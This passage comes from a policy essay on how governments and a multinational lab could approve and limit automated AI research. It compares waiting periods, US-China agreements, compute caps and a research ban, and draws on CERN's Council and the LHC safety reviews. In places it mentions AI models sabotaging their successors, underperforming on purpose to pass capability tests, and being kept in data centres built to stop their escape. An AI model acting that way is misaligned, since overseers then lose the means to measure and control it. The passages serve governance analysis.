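After 60 days, members could let a new model take over the work they had already approved for the old one, unless the expert board had objected. They would need to vote only if management wanted to hand over more of the research than before, such as the choice of experiments. The waiting period alone wouldn't require that vote, because it doesn't restrict what a model may do afterward.

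The treaty also has to settle what happens if members still disagree when the 60 days run out. It would be better to let the new model do the work members had already approved, and forbid further automation until they agreed, than to free the model for any use or bar it from all research. Freeing it would let a director who wanted more automation simply wait for the deadline, while barring it would let one bloc hold up the lab's ordinary work to win a contract. Under the better default, a member that stalled for favours would have little to bargain with, and one with real doubts could still refuse the step that worried it. The expert board could extend the wait by 30 days at a time, as Amodei's agency could, if it published its reasons.

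## US and Chinese limits on AI research in place of single approvals

A waiting period determines when a lab may start using a new model for research, but doesn't limit how much research the model may then do. Two proposed agreements between the United States and China would limit the amount. The governments would agree on rules once and apply them to every lab, so nobody would have to approve projects one at a time. One agreement would let AI research continue at a controlled pace, and the other would ban most of it.

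### Plan A and its moving ceiling

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of what its six authors think governments should do, which they call Plan A. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until 2040. Without government action, companies in the story would have built it in 2030, according to the launch post, also titled *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

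The deal starts with chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new one to a licensed buyer. They would find most of the old ones through sales records and the huge electricity use of large data centres. The scenario estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each government would then move its chips to data centres that the other's auditors could inspect, using monitoring technology that would take a year or two to get ready.

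The two governments would then set a ceiling on how capable any model may be, and raise it together at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. In the story, the ceiling rises from the early 2030s and stops in the middle of the decade, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these expert-level models then work on alignment inside data centres built to keep them from escaping, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them. The governments allow more capable models only when they are very sure that AI is aligned.

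Plan A depends on automated research and would allow far more of it than any lab does today, but it would limit what the automated researchers could build. The United States and China would set that limit. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Mid-sized countries would have less say than under MacAskill's treaty, which, as summarised, requires six of nine founders to agree to major decisions.

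### Research in the open

Under Plan A, labs would have to publish all their AI research, so each country could see what the other's AI researchers were trying. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the benefit in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". For example, if agents in China found a training method that made a model's reasoning unreadable, American officials could see it and seek a ban in both countries before anyone used it on a large model.

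Openness also makes racing less attractive, because a company that finds a better algorithm has to give it to its competitors. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested using this effect within the United States by requiring companies to spend perhaps 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published its work, not judge whether it was really safety research, which is often impossible. A company that used this computing power to improve its own models would also help its rivals improve theirs.

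The drawback of open research is that anyone running a secret project could read it too. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues think it less desirable for the United States to publish all its AI research alone than as part of a deal. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the work. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages on a single mathematics problem, and officials looking for a dangerous idea in that much material would need AI to search it. Open research would be more useful for enforcing a ban on methods that people can recognise than for noticing that many harmless-looking experiments add up to something new.

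### How a research compute cap works

A ceiling on capability needs a treaty and good tests of what models can do. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen, two of Plan A's authors, proposed a research compute cap as a step that companies or a single government could take sooner. The company would sort everything that ran on its computers into a few categories, and an outside auditor would check the result. The cap would then limit the share that went to making AI more capable. Their illustration of a company before and after such a change looks like this:

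| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Running AI researchers counts toward the cap, as do experiments, training and producing training data. Work that improves both safety and capability counts in full, so a lab gains nothing by calling it safety research. Dean and Larsen would have companies describe perhaps 30 of the projects they left out of the cap, so that outsiders can check whether those projects were classified correctly. An auditor would choose the projects at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection. Dean and Larsen think the extra checks they recommend could limit the error to about 6%. If that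 means 6% of all the company's computing power, a lab with a 15% cap might be using 21%.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, compared with a few months for the waiting periods that Amodei proposed. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to negotiate Plan A or a ban.

A cap limits computers rather than researchers, and a lab with automated research can multiply its researchers quickly. To see how much that would help, suppose AI does all the research at a lab with 100 units of computing power for AI research, of which 10 run AI researchers and 90 run experiments. Tadepalli's formula then gives the pace of software progress as labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where research compute includes only the computing power for experiments.

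| What changes | AI researchers | Computing power for experiments | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Models become ten times cheaper to run | 10× | 1× | 3.5× |
| Models become ten times cheaper, and a cap cuts the 100 units to 25 | 2.5× | 0.25× | 0.9× |
| Models cost the same, and the lab splits the 100 units as well as it can | 5.5× | 0.5× | 1.9× |
| Models cost the same, and all 100 units run researchers | 10× | None | Stops |

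Ten times as many researchers make progress only 3.5 times faster, because each can run only a tenth as many experiments. Even that gain requires models that need less computing power to run. Otherwise, running the extra researchers takes computing power away from the experiments, and the lab's pace slightly less than doubles at best. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, as some researchers think, the gain would be smaller still.

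But the cap has to be lowered over time to keep research at a fixed speed. In the third row, a cap that takes away three quarters of the lab's research computing slows the lab by only about a tenth once models are ten times cheaper to run. The cap still has a large effect, because the lab would have gone 3.5 times faster without it.

A percentage cap also allows more research as a company adds computers. A company that cuts its research share from 60% to 15% will use as much computing power for research as before once it owns four times as many computers. Westover (2026) avoids this problem in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* by suggesting a cap of zero or of 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026.

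### Caps compared with safety cases and delays

In a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover mainly argues against using safety cases to decide when to slow down. Under that approach, a company carries on until outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. The approach also overlooks theft, since spies can steal a dangerous training method from a company with poor security even if the company never builds a dangerous model.

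Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would rely on their impressions while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would probably carry on as before with official approval. Regulators could also favour one company over another, since nobody could prove that a judgment was biased. A cap is much easier to check, and because it takes effect now, a rival country would find it more believable than a promise to stop later.

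Three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had viewed safety cases more favorably. They thought a well-run system of risk assessment would be better than a constant cap, because most of the time gained by a cap comes early, when models are weaker and extra time is less useful. Risk assessment also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs and to withdraw a model that misbehaves, whereas a company can stay under its cap while running a model that has just tried to sabotage its successor. But they warned that a poor version of risk assessment could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate.

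These positions are compatible, because Westover is writing about what governments could do immediately, and Lifland and colleagues about what governments might learn to do well with practice. Anthropic relied on its own staff's judgment to decide whether its pace had doubled, which favours Westover's position for now. But a cap is a poor substitute for examining what a particular model does, and a lab could easily be subject to both.

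The AI Futures Project is less sure whether caps are better than deployment lags, its name for rules like Amodei's waiting period. On balance, elifland and romeo think caps are "similarly good or slightly better", but they would prefer both. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag slows it most when models are improving fast and people most need the time. A lag also delays when a model could sabotage AI research. If the lab can sell a model during the lag, the public sees that model before it starts work on its successor.

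Both rules need mostly the same records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break a lag rule by running a forbidden model on computers that the auditors didn't know about. Lifland also warns against relying on approval for large training runs, because a lab could save up improvements while it waited and use them all at once when it got permission. MacAskill's draft treaty relies on such approval for members' own projects.

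The think tank IFP proposes acting only if automated research turns out to be dangerous. Its plan would set thresholds for the riskiest activities and encourage any lab that passed one to move staff and computing power to new applications or to making automated research safer. This has no downside if the danger never appears. But someone has to recognise in time that a lab has passed a threshold, and the companies' own thresholds give little reason to expect that.

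### Banning the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China stop such research altogether, possibly for decades. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. An Executive Council, at first just those two countries, would govern the agreement and try to persuade every other state to join.

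The agreement sets limits on training by the number of arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

The upper limit is a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's treaty would require approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and companies could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

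Members would also ban research that improves general-purpose AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, so a limit on computing alone would soon have little effect. At that rate, after three years a permitted training run could match one that now needs 27 times as much computing. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by about a factor of seven.

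Inspectors would verify the training limits by monitoring chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. To detect the research itself, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills.

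Automated research undermines that last argument. Interviewing every expert in a country reveals much less if a dozen people can direct ten thousand agents. The authors anticipated this problem. They wanted to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI development, because governments would then have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which requires more intrusive inspection. Labs are now close to that point and may have passed it. An agreement signed now would need limits on the use of existing models, which the 2025 design left out.

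The two plans differ most on whether AI can help make itself safe. Under Plan A, expert-level AIs do most of the alignment work. Scher and colleagues think this might succeed if done with far more caution than companies now show, but call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI strong enough to solve the problem may not be safe to trust with it. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors does little to settle this, because people chose the problem and the scoring.

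### Hidden chips and other objections

Under either plan, a government could cheat by hiding chips. Plan A expects China to hide the 1.5% that inspectors miss, and calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with them. This is one reason it opposes waiting much longer than 2040. A hidden project would probably matter more under a ban, because no one else would be advancing. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the agreement.

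Efficiency gains make hiding easier. If efficiency kept tripling each year, 16 unmonitored chips could do three years from now what 432 can do today. Banning the research is meant to prevent this. Plan A deals with only part of the problem. Its ceiling applies to what a model can do, however little computing it took to train, but this works only in data centres that auditors can enter, not at hidden sites. The ceiling also depends on honest test results, and a company might train a model to do badly on purpose. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks.

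A deal could also collapse. Astral Codex Ten points to the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. If an AI deal collapsed, each country would have many chips that it hadn't been using for capability research and could switch over at once, so the race might restart faster than before. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence where each side could destroy the other's computers.

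Critics of the ban worry about the power it would give governments to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. To limit abuse, they would narrow these powers and have several countries share them. They also accept that the world would go without the benefits of better AI while the ban lasted.

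The most serious objection to both plans is that the governments may not agree to them. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will did not exist in 2025, and proposed starting with smaller steps to build confidence. Tóth Csaba, a commenter on Plan A's launch post, doubted that politicians would ever see AI and China as a single problem. If they did, Tóth argued, the American government would take over the AI companies. The same question of who approves automated research would then come up inside a national project.

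### What the two governments have said

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

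The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks.

Neither government mentioned AI research in these remarks. A country could have an officer approve every military decision and still let AI design its next model unsupervised. "Always under human control" could cover automated research, but like the Beijing scientists' "human approval", it doesn't specify who would exercise the control or how. Later in November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The incident channel might develop into the confidence-building that Scher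 and colleagues want first, but the two countries are still far from agreeing to a shared ceiling or a ban.

### A yearly budget for automated research

The member states that own a multinational lab can limit its AI research without waiting for Washington and Beijing. Westover thinks that, ideally, a competent organisation would continuously decide how much AI research was wise, but that nobody could get a whole industry to agree to this or write it into law. This is much easier in a single lab, whose owners already have to approve its spending. Once a year, the member states could decide how much computing power the lab may use for AI research, and management would choose the projects.

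The budget should be a fixed amount of computing, measured in hours on a standard chip, so that it doesn't grow when the lab buys more computers. It should cover AI researchers and their experiments, including any models or computers the lab rents. Work to make the lab's products cheaper to run would also count.

A single total would control the speed of research, but a lab could stay within it without anyone checking the results. The budget therefore needs a separate line for research without close human review, starting at zero, that only the member states could raise. They would vote on how much of this research to allow instead of approving each programme.

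Members would also have to adjust the budget for efficiency gains. If AI researchers and experiments both became three times cheaper, last year's budget would buy three times as much research, so members who wanted the same amount would have to cut the budget by two thirds. An outside evaluator could estimate the gain before each vote. The estimate would be rough, because published figures differ so much, but without one, members could triple the pace of research without realizing it.

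This matters most when members can't agree. If last year's budget carried over, members who wanted faster research could block a new one, because the same budget would support more research as efficiency improved. If the budget fell to zero, any large bloc could threaten to close the programme. The fairest default would be last year's budget reduced by the estimated efficiency gain, which keeps the amount of research roughly constant. Members could still bargain, but a government holding out for a data centre would usually be arguing over a few percent of the budget rather than whether the research happened at all.

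Because AI can progress a lot in a year, the expert board should be able to freeze part of the budget if a model misbehaves or progress is much faster than expected. Any increase would need a new vote. Gan found that fixing shares of computing power before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety research also makes AI more capable. It often does, so the lab should count safety research of that kind against the research budget, as Dean and Larsen suggest.

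The hardest choice would be what share of its computers the lab could use for AI research. By Tadepalli's formula, a lab that used 15% of its computers this way would make software progress at about a quarter of the pace of a rival that used 64%, if both had the same number of computers and similar models. A multinational lab would probably also have fewer computers. If the leading companies published audited accounts of their computing, the members could at least see how much their rivals used for AI research and decide each year how large a gap to accept.

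## CERN's Council and AI labs planned on its model

Twenty-five countries own CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and their governments vote on its budget each year. CERN has also had to answer a claim that one of its machines might destroy the Earth. Its history shows how governments approve a huge research programme and who decides when someone alleges an extreme risk.

### What the member states decide

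CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts the laboratory under a Council of up to two delegates from each member state. Each state has one vote, however much it pays. The number of votes needed for a decision depends on its subject.

| Decision | Votes needed | With 25 members |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new programme, or change a programme's definition | Two thirds of all members | 17 |
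| Appoint or dismiss the Director-General | Two thirds of all members | 17 |
| Adopt the budget | Two thirds of members present and voting | 17 if everyone votes |
| Admit a new member | All members | 25 |
| Amend the Convention | All members, in writing | 25 |
| Most other matters | More than half of members present and voting | 13 if everyone votes |

Where the rule is two thirds of all members, a country that abstains or stays at home has in effect voted no.

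The Director-General runs the laboratory and attends Council meetings without a vote. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. The Council settles scientific policy and approves programmes, but the Convention doesn't list choosing individual experiments among the Council's functions. So the members vote on a programme, and management can carry out the work within it.

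When the Council approves a new programme, it must also define it, and both the approval and any later change to the definition need two thirds of the votes. An AI lab could benefit from this rule by specifying in its programme's definition that people choose the experiments and check the results. Giving either job to the models would then require a vote. If the definition were only "developing frontier AI models", the director could hand all the research to AI without one. Members could also tighten the definition later by the same majority, whereas changing CERN's treaty requires every member's agreement.

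### How the Large Hadron Collider won approval

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide at very high energy. In December 1991 the Council unanimously called it the "right machine" for CERN's future and asked for a full proposal within two years, according to CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008).

Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the incoming Director-General, presented that proposal on December 17, 1993. CERN (1993) put the machine's cost at 2,230 million Swiss francs. An outside committee under Robert Aymar, of the French atomic energy commission, had found the design feasible and recommended rapid approval.

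The Council hoped to decide by the middle of 1994. It had already accepted the scientific case, so the argument was about money. To finish on time, CERN needed 500 million francs more than its expected budget, nearly a fifth of the total cost, which had reached 2,660 million. Countries outside CERN might pay some of the extra money, but they were unlikely to say how much until the Council had approved the project. In April, 18 of the 19 members backed a resolution supporting the collider, and Spain abstained. The resolution (CERN, 1994) asked for final approval "by general consensus", a much higher bar than the Convention's two-thirds majority.

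At the June meeting, 17 countries voted yes, while Germany and the United Kingdom said they weren't ready. Approval required 13 votes, but five of the 17 countries still had to consult their governments (CERN, 1994), which left only 12 firm votes. The delegates kept the session open rather than force a decision.

In July a British minister, Baroness Blatch, told the House of Lords that the delay arose because Britain and Germany wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay extra (Hansard, 1994). She also complained about the voting rules, because four countries supplied 70% of CERN's money but ten countries that together supplied 8% could vote for higher spending. The Convention's two-thirds rule for the budget would not have solved this, because the other fifteen members could still have outvoted the four.

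The Council approved the collider by consensus on December 16, 1994, nearly a year after the proposal and three years after endorsing the idea. The terms addressed each of the objections. CERN (1994) announced them, and *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà, 1995) describes them in more detail.

| Concern | What changed |
|---|---|
| The host countries benefit most | France and Switzerland pay about 200 million francs extra |
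| Small payers can outvote large ones | Budget decisions need a majority of members that together pay 70% |
| The project may cost too much | The budget gets no inflation increase for three years, and only a partial one afterwards |
| Outside money may not arrive | CERN builds the machine in two stages, with a review by the end of 1997 |
| Germany is paying for reunification | Its share stays at 22.5% until the end of 1998 |

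The new budget rule was a compromise between equal votes and the ownership-weighted votes in MacAskill's draft treaty. Under it, the four largest payers needed six other countries to make a majority of 19, and the small payers could no longer raise spending without most of the large ones. Germany could block a budget with any partners that together paid just over 7.5%. An AI lab could use the same rule for votes on automated research, but the reasoning is weaker there, because paying more gives a country a better claim to decide how the lab spends the money than how much danger everyone else should accept.

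Under the compromise, the collider would have had only two thirds of its main magnets in the first stage, and many people doubted that anyone could build it that way. Nobody had to try, because the Council approved the full machine in a single stage in December 1996. The Council also cut CERN's budget after Germany asked to pay less, although the United States had understood that its contribution would improve the collider, not save the members money. Governments negotiating over automated research could reach a similar compromise, such as allowing half as many agents as the director wanted. That would cost less, but the agents' results would not be checked any more closely.

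The LHC also gives some idea of how friendly governments bargain. Spain, which had abstained in April, owed CERN 148 million francs for 1992 and 1993. At the June session it agreed to repay the debt, the Council cut Spain's contributions by an average of 23% over five years, and Spain voted for the collider. CERN gave Spain's economic difficulties as the reason for the discount, and there is no evidence that the discount was given in exchange for the vote, though it would be hard for an outsider to tell.

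Contracts were another source of friction, and CERN had just adopted a standing rule for awarding them. From January 1994, if the lowest bidder came from a country that already received its fair share of orders, CERN would negotiate with the two lowest bidders from countries that did not, provided their bids were within 20% of the lowest. This gives a government less reason to hold up a vote until its companies get an order, even if considering higher bids seems wasteful.

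### The claim that the collider could destroy the Earth

None of the 1994 terms dealt with catastrophe. In 1999, when journalists asked whether an American collider might create a black hole, physicists replied that no machine in the foreseeable future could. Two years later, two groups of theorists calculated that the LHC might create black holes if space had hidden extra dimensions. One group suggested a rate of about one a second, according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009). By then the Council had approved the collider and construction was well under way. Members who vote at the start of a programme can't assess risks that nobody has thought of yet.

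CERN's management asked a panel of scientists to examine the danger. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) had six authors, five from other institutions in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany and one from CERN. It concluded that any black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once, by a process called Hawking radiation. Most physicists believe in Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped to establish the theory, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question whether real black holes evaporate.

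As the start-up approached, management commissioned a second assessment, from a panel with much closer ties to the laboratory than the first. The published version of *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) lists four of its five authors in CERN's theory division and the fifth at an institute in Moscow. Johnson counts all five as CERN theorists because an earlier version gave the fifth a CERN affiliation too.

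Its main argument was stronger, though, because it did not depend on Hawking radiation. Over billions of years, more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. That amounts to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and the Earth has survived. The Earth would stop most black holes made by cosmic rays, because they would carry an electric charge. But an uncharged one might pass straight through, whereas one made by a collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged black holes and have also survived being hit by cosmic rays for a very long time.

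The Council's part was small. According to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the Council's president asked the committee, which advises the Council, for an independent opinion. Five scientists, one of them a Nobel laureate, checked the assessment, and the full committee of 20 unanimously endorsed their conclusion. The Council heard the result on June 20, 2008, about two months before the planned start. CERN (2008) described a presentation to the delegates and a supportive statement by the Council's president, but no vote on whether the risk was acceptable.

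Member states could still look into the question themselves. The German parliament's research service finished a paper, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), ten days after the Council meeting. Germany's Constitutional Court later relied on physicists, as the Council had. It rejected a woman's attempt to stop the collider, partly because "overwhelming scientific opinion" held that it was safe, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

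Those physicists may not have been independent of CERN. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, points out that about half the world's particle physicists come to CERN for their research, and that most of the others know them. Robert Aymar, the outside expert of 1993, was CERN's Director-General by the time of the second assessment. John Ellis, who co-wrote that assessment, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

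That remark sounds worse than it probably was. Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument answered each new speculation, and he added that people had a right to expect CERN to show its safety arguments were valid. Astronomers can also check whether white dwarfs exist, regardless of who employs Ellis. Johnson doesn't claim that the collider is dangerous. But CERN had to replace its safety argument after a confident report, which had followed a mistaken assurance from 1999, and that is a fair reason to want reviewers with nothing to gain.

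Good reviewers also miss things. In 2007 one of the collider's magnet units broke apart in a test because of a simple error in balancing forces, which reviewers had missed in four engineering reviews. In 2008, shortly after the launch, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 more. These accidents had nothing to do with black holes and don't show that the physics was wrong, but they suggest that an AI lab's council should ask what happens if its experts are mistaken, even when they all agree.

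### Where the comparison with AI fails

At CERN, governments voted on the money and the programme, while scientists judged the extreme risk. This was a reasonable way to divide the work because the scientists had unusually good evidence: similar collisions had already occurred in nature many times. There is no comparable evidence for automated AI research. The best available comes from earlier, weaker models, and people disagree about whether a stronger one will behave the same way. How much risk to accept would therefore remain a political choice.

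CERN's critics could also read the safety argument. The Convention requires the laboratory to publish its results, and the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga could publicly challenge the 2008 analysis, whose authors answered some of his objections. A frontier AI lab would have to keep much of its evidence secret to protect its models from theft. Outside critics could not examine that evidence, so the member states would need their own evaluators inside the lab.

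Another difference is that an AI system could help design its successor, which a collider cannot do. The LHC's first run reached 8 trillion electron volts, and engineers spent two years refitting it before it could run at 13. Any larger step needs a new machine, which the Council can anticipate decades ahead. The LHC will run until the early 2040s, and in May 2026 the members asked for a plan that would let them decide by 2028 on a 90-kilometre ring to follow it, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). An AI lab that automated its research might produce several generations of models between the request for a plan and the vote. Permission for automated research therefore has to expire, even though a single approval can last for the life of a collider.

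CERN could also delay with little risk. The United States had cancelled the LHC's larger rival, the Superconducting Super Collider, shortly before the LHC proposal reached the Council. The project lost some momentum when the Council kept its June session open for another six months, but no competitor was about to overtake CERN, and the particles it hoped to find would still be there. An AI lab faces more pressure because, at the current rate, its rivals' time horizons can grow tenfold within a year.

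CERN spent most of its year deciding who would pay, however. An AI lab's founders could settle that in the treaty, long before anyone asked to automate research. They could also drop the custom of waiting for consensus. With both changes, CERN's rule requiring the votes of two thirds of all members might produce decisions quite quickly. The LHC history doesn't show whether governments would vote promptly on a danger they disagreed about, because CERN's members never had to hold such a vote.

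### AI labs on CERN's model

"CERN for AI" has become a popular phrase for rather different plans. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used it for a blueprint published in 2025. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, had campaigned under the same slogan for years. *We Need a CERN for AI*, a study of that campaign, found that it had not reached the European Union's formal agenda, mainly because leading researchers disagreed about whether Europe needed a central facility. Some preferred to spread the computers and research teams across existing centres. CERN's founders had presented a more united front. The choice between one site and many matters for automated research because member states can enforce a vote much more easily in one central lab than across a dozen institutes, each with its own director.

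In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. If the ban held, the consortium would be as free of rivals as CERN was in 1994, and its members could take a year over a decision. Unlike CERN, though, it would have a monopoly on a dangerous technology. If it automated its research too early, nobody outside it would have a comparable system with which to respond, so the case for a vote by the members would be stronger than in an ordinary shared lab.

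The November 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues describes a lab closer to the one considered here. It cites CERN alongside Airbus, the fusion project ITER and others, and suggests that members could contribute in proportion, as they do at CERN, with money, computing power, data or staff. Abecassis and colleagues are warier of CERN's pace. They want to avoid the "lengthy consensus processes" that have slowed some earlier projects, and say all these precedents would need significant changes to be fast enough for AI. Member states would oversee the lab, and its leaders would have "operational autonomy".

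The blueprint doesn't specify who would approve internal deployment or automated research. Its authors must have thought of AI improving itself, since they expect advanced models to speed up innovation in everything from chips to software. They may have wanted to leave the choice to the founding governments, as they do with some other decisions. But the options they list for the founders are to license the finished models, run them centrally for the members, release them openly, or combine these approaches. The options cover who gets to use the models, not what the lab may do with them in its own research.

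Under such a plan, the director would probably treat automated research as an operational matter. Member states might first hear of it when the director asked for more computers. At CERN, the Council would at least have voted on a request that large.
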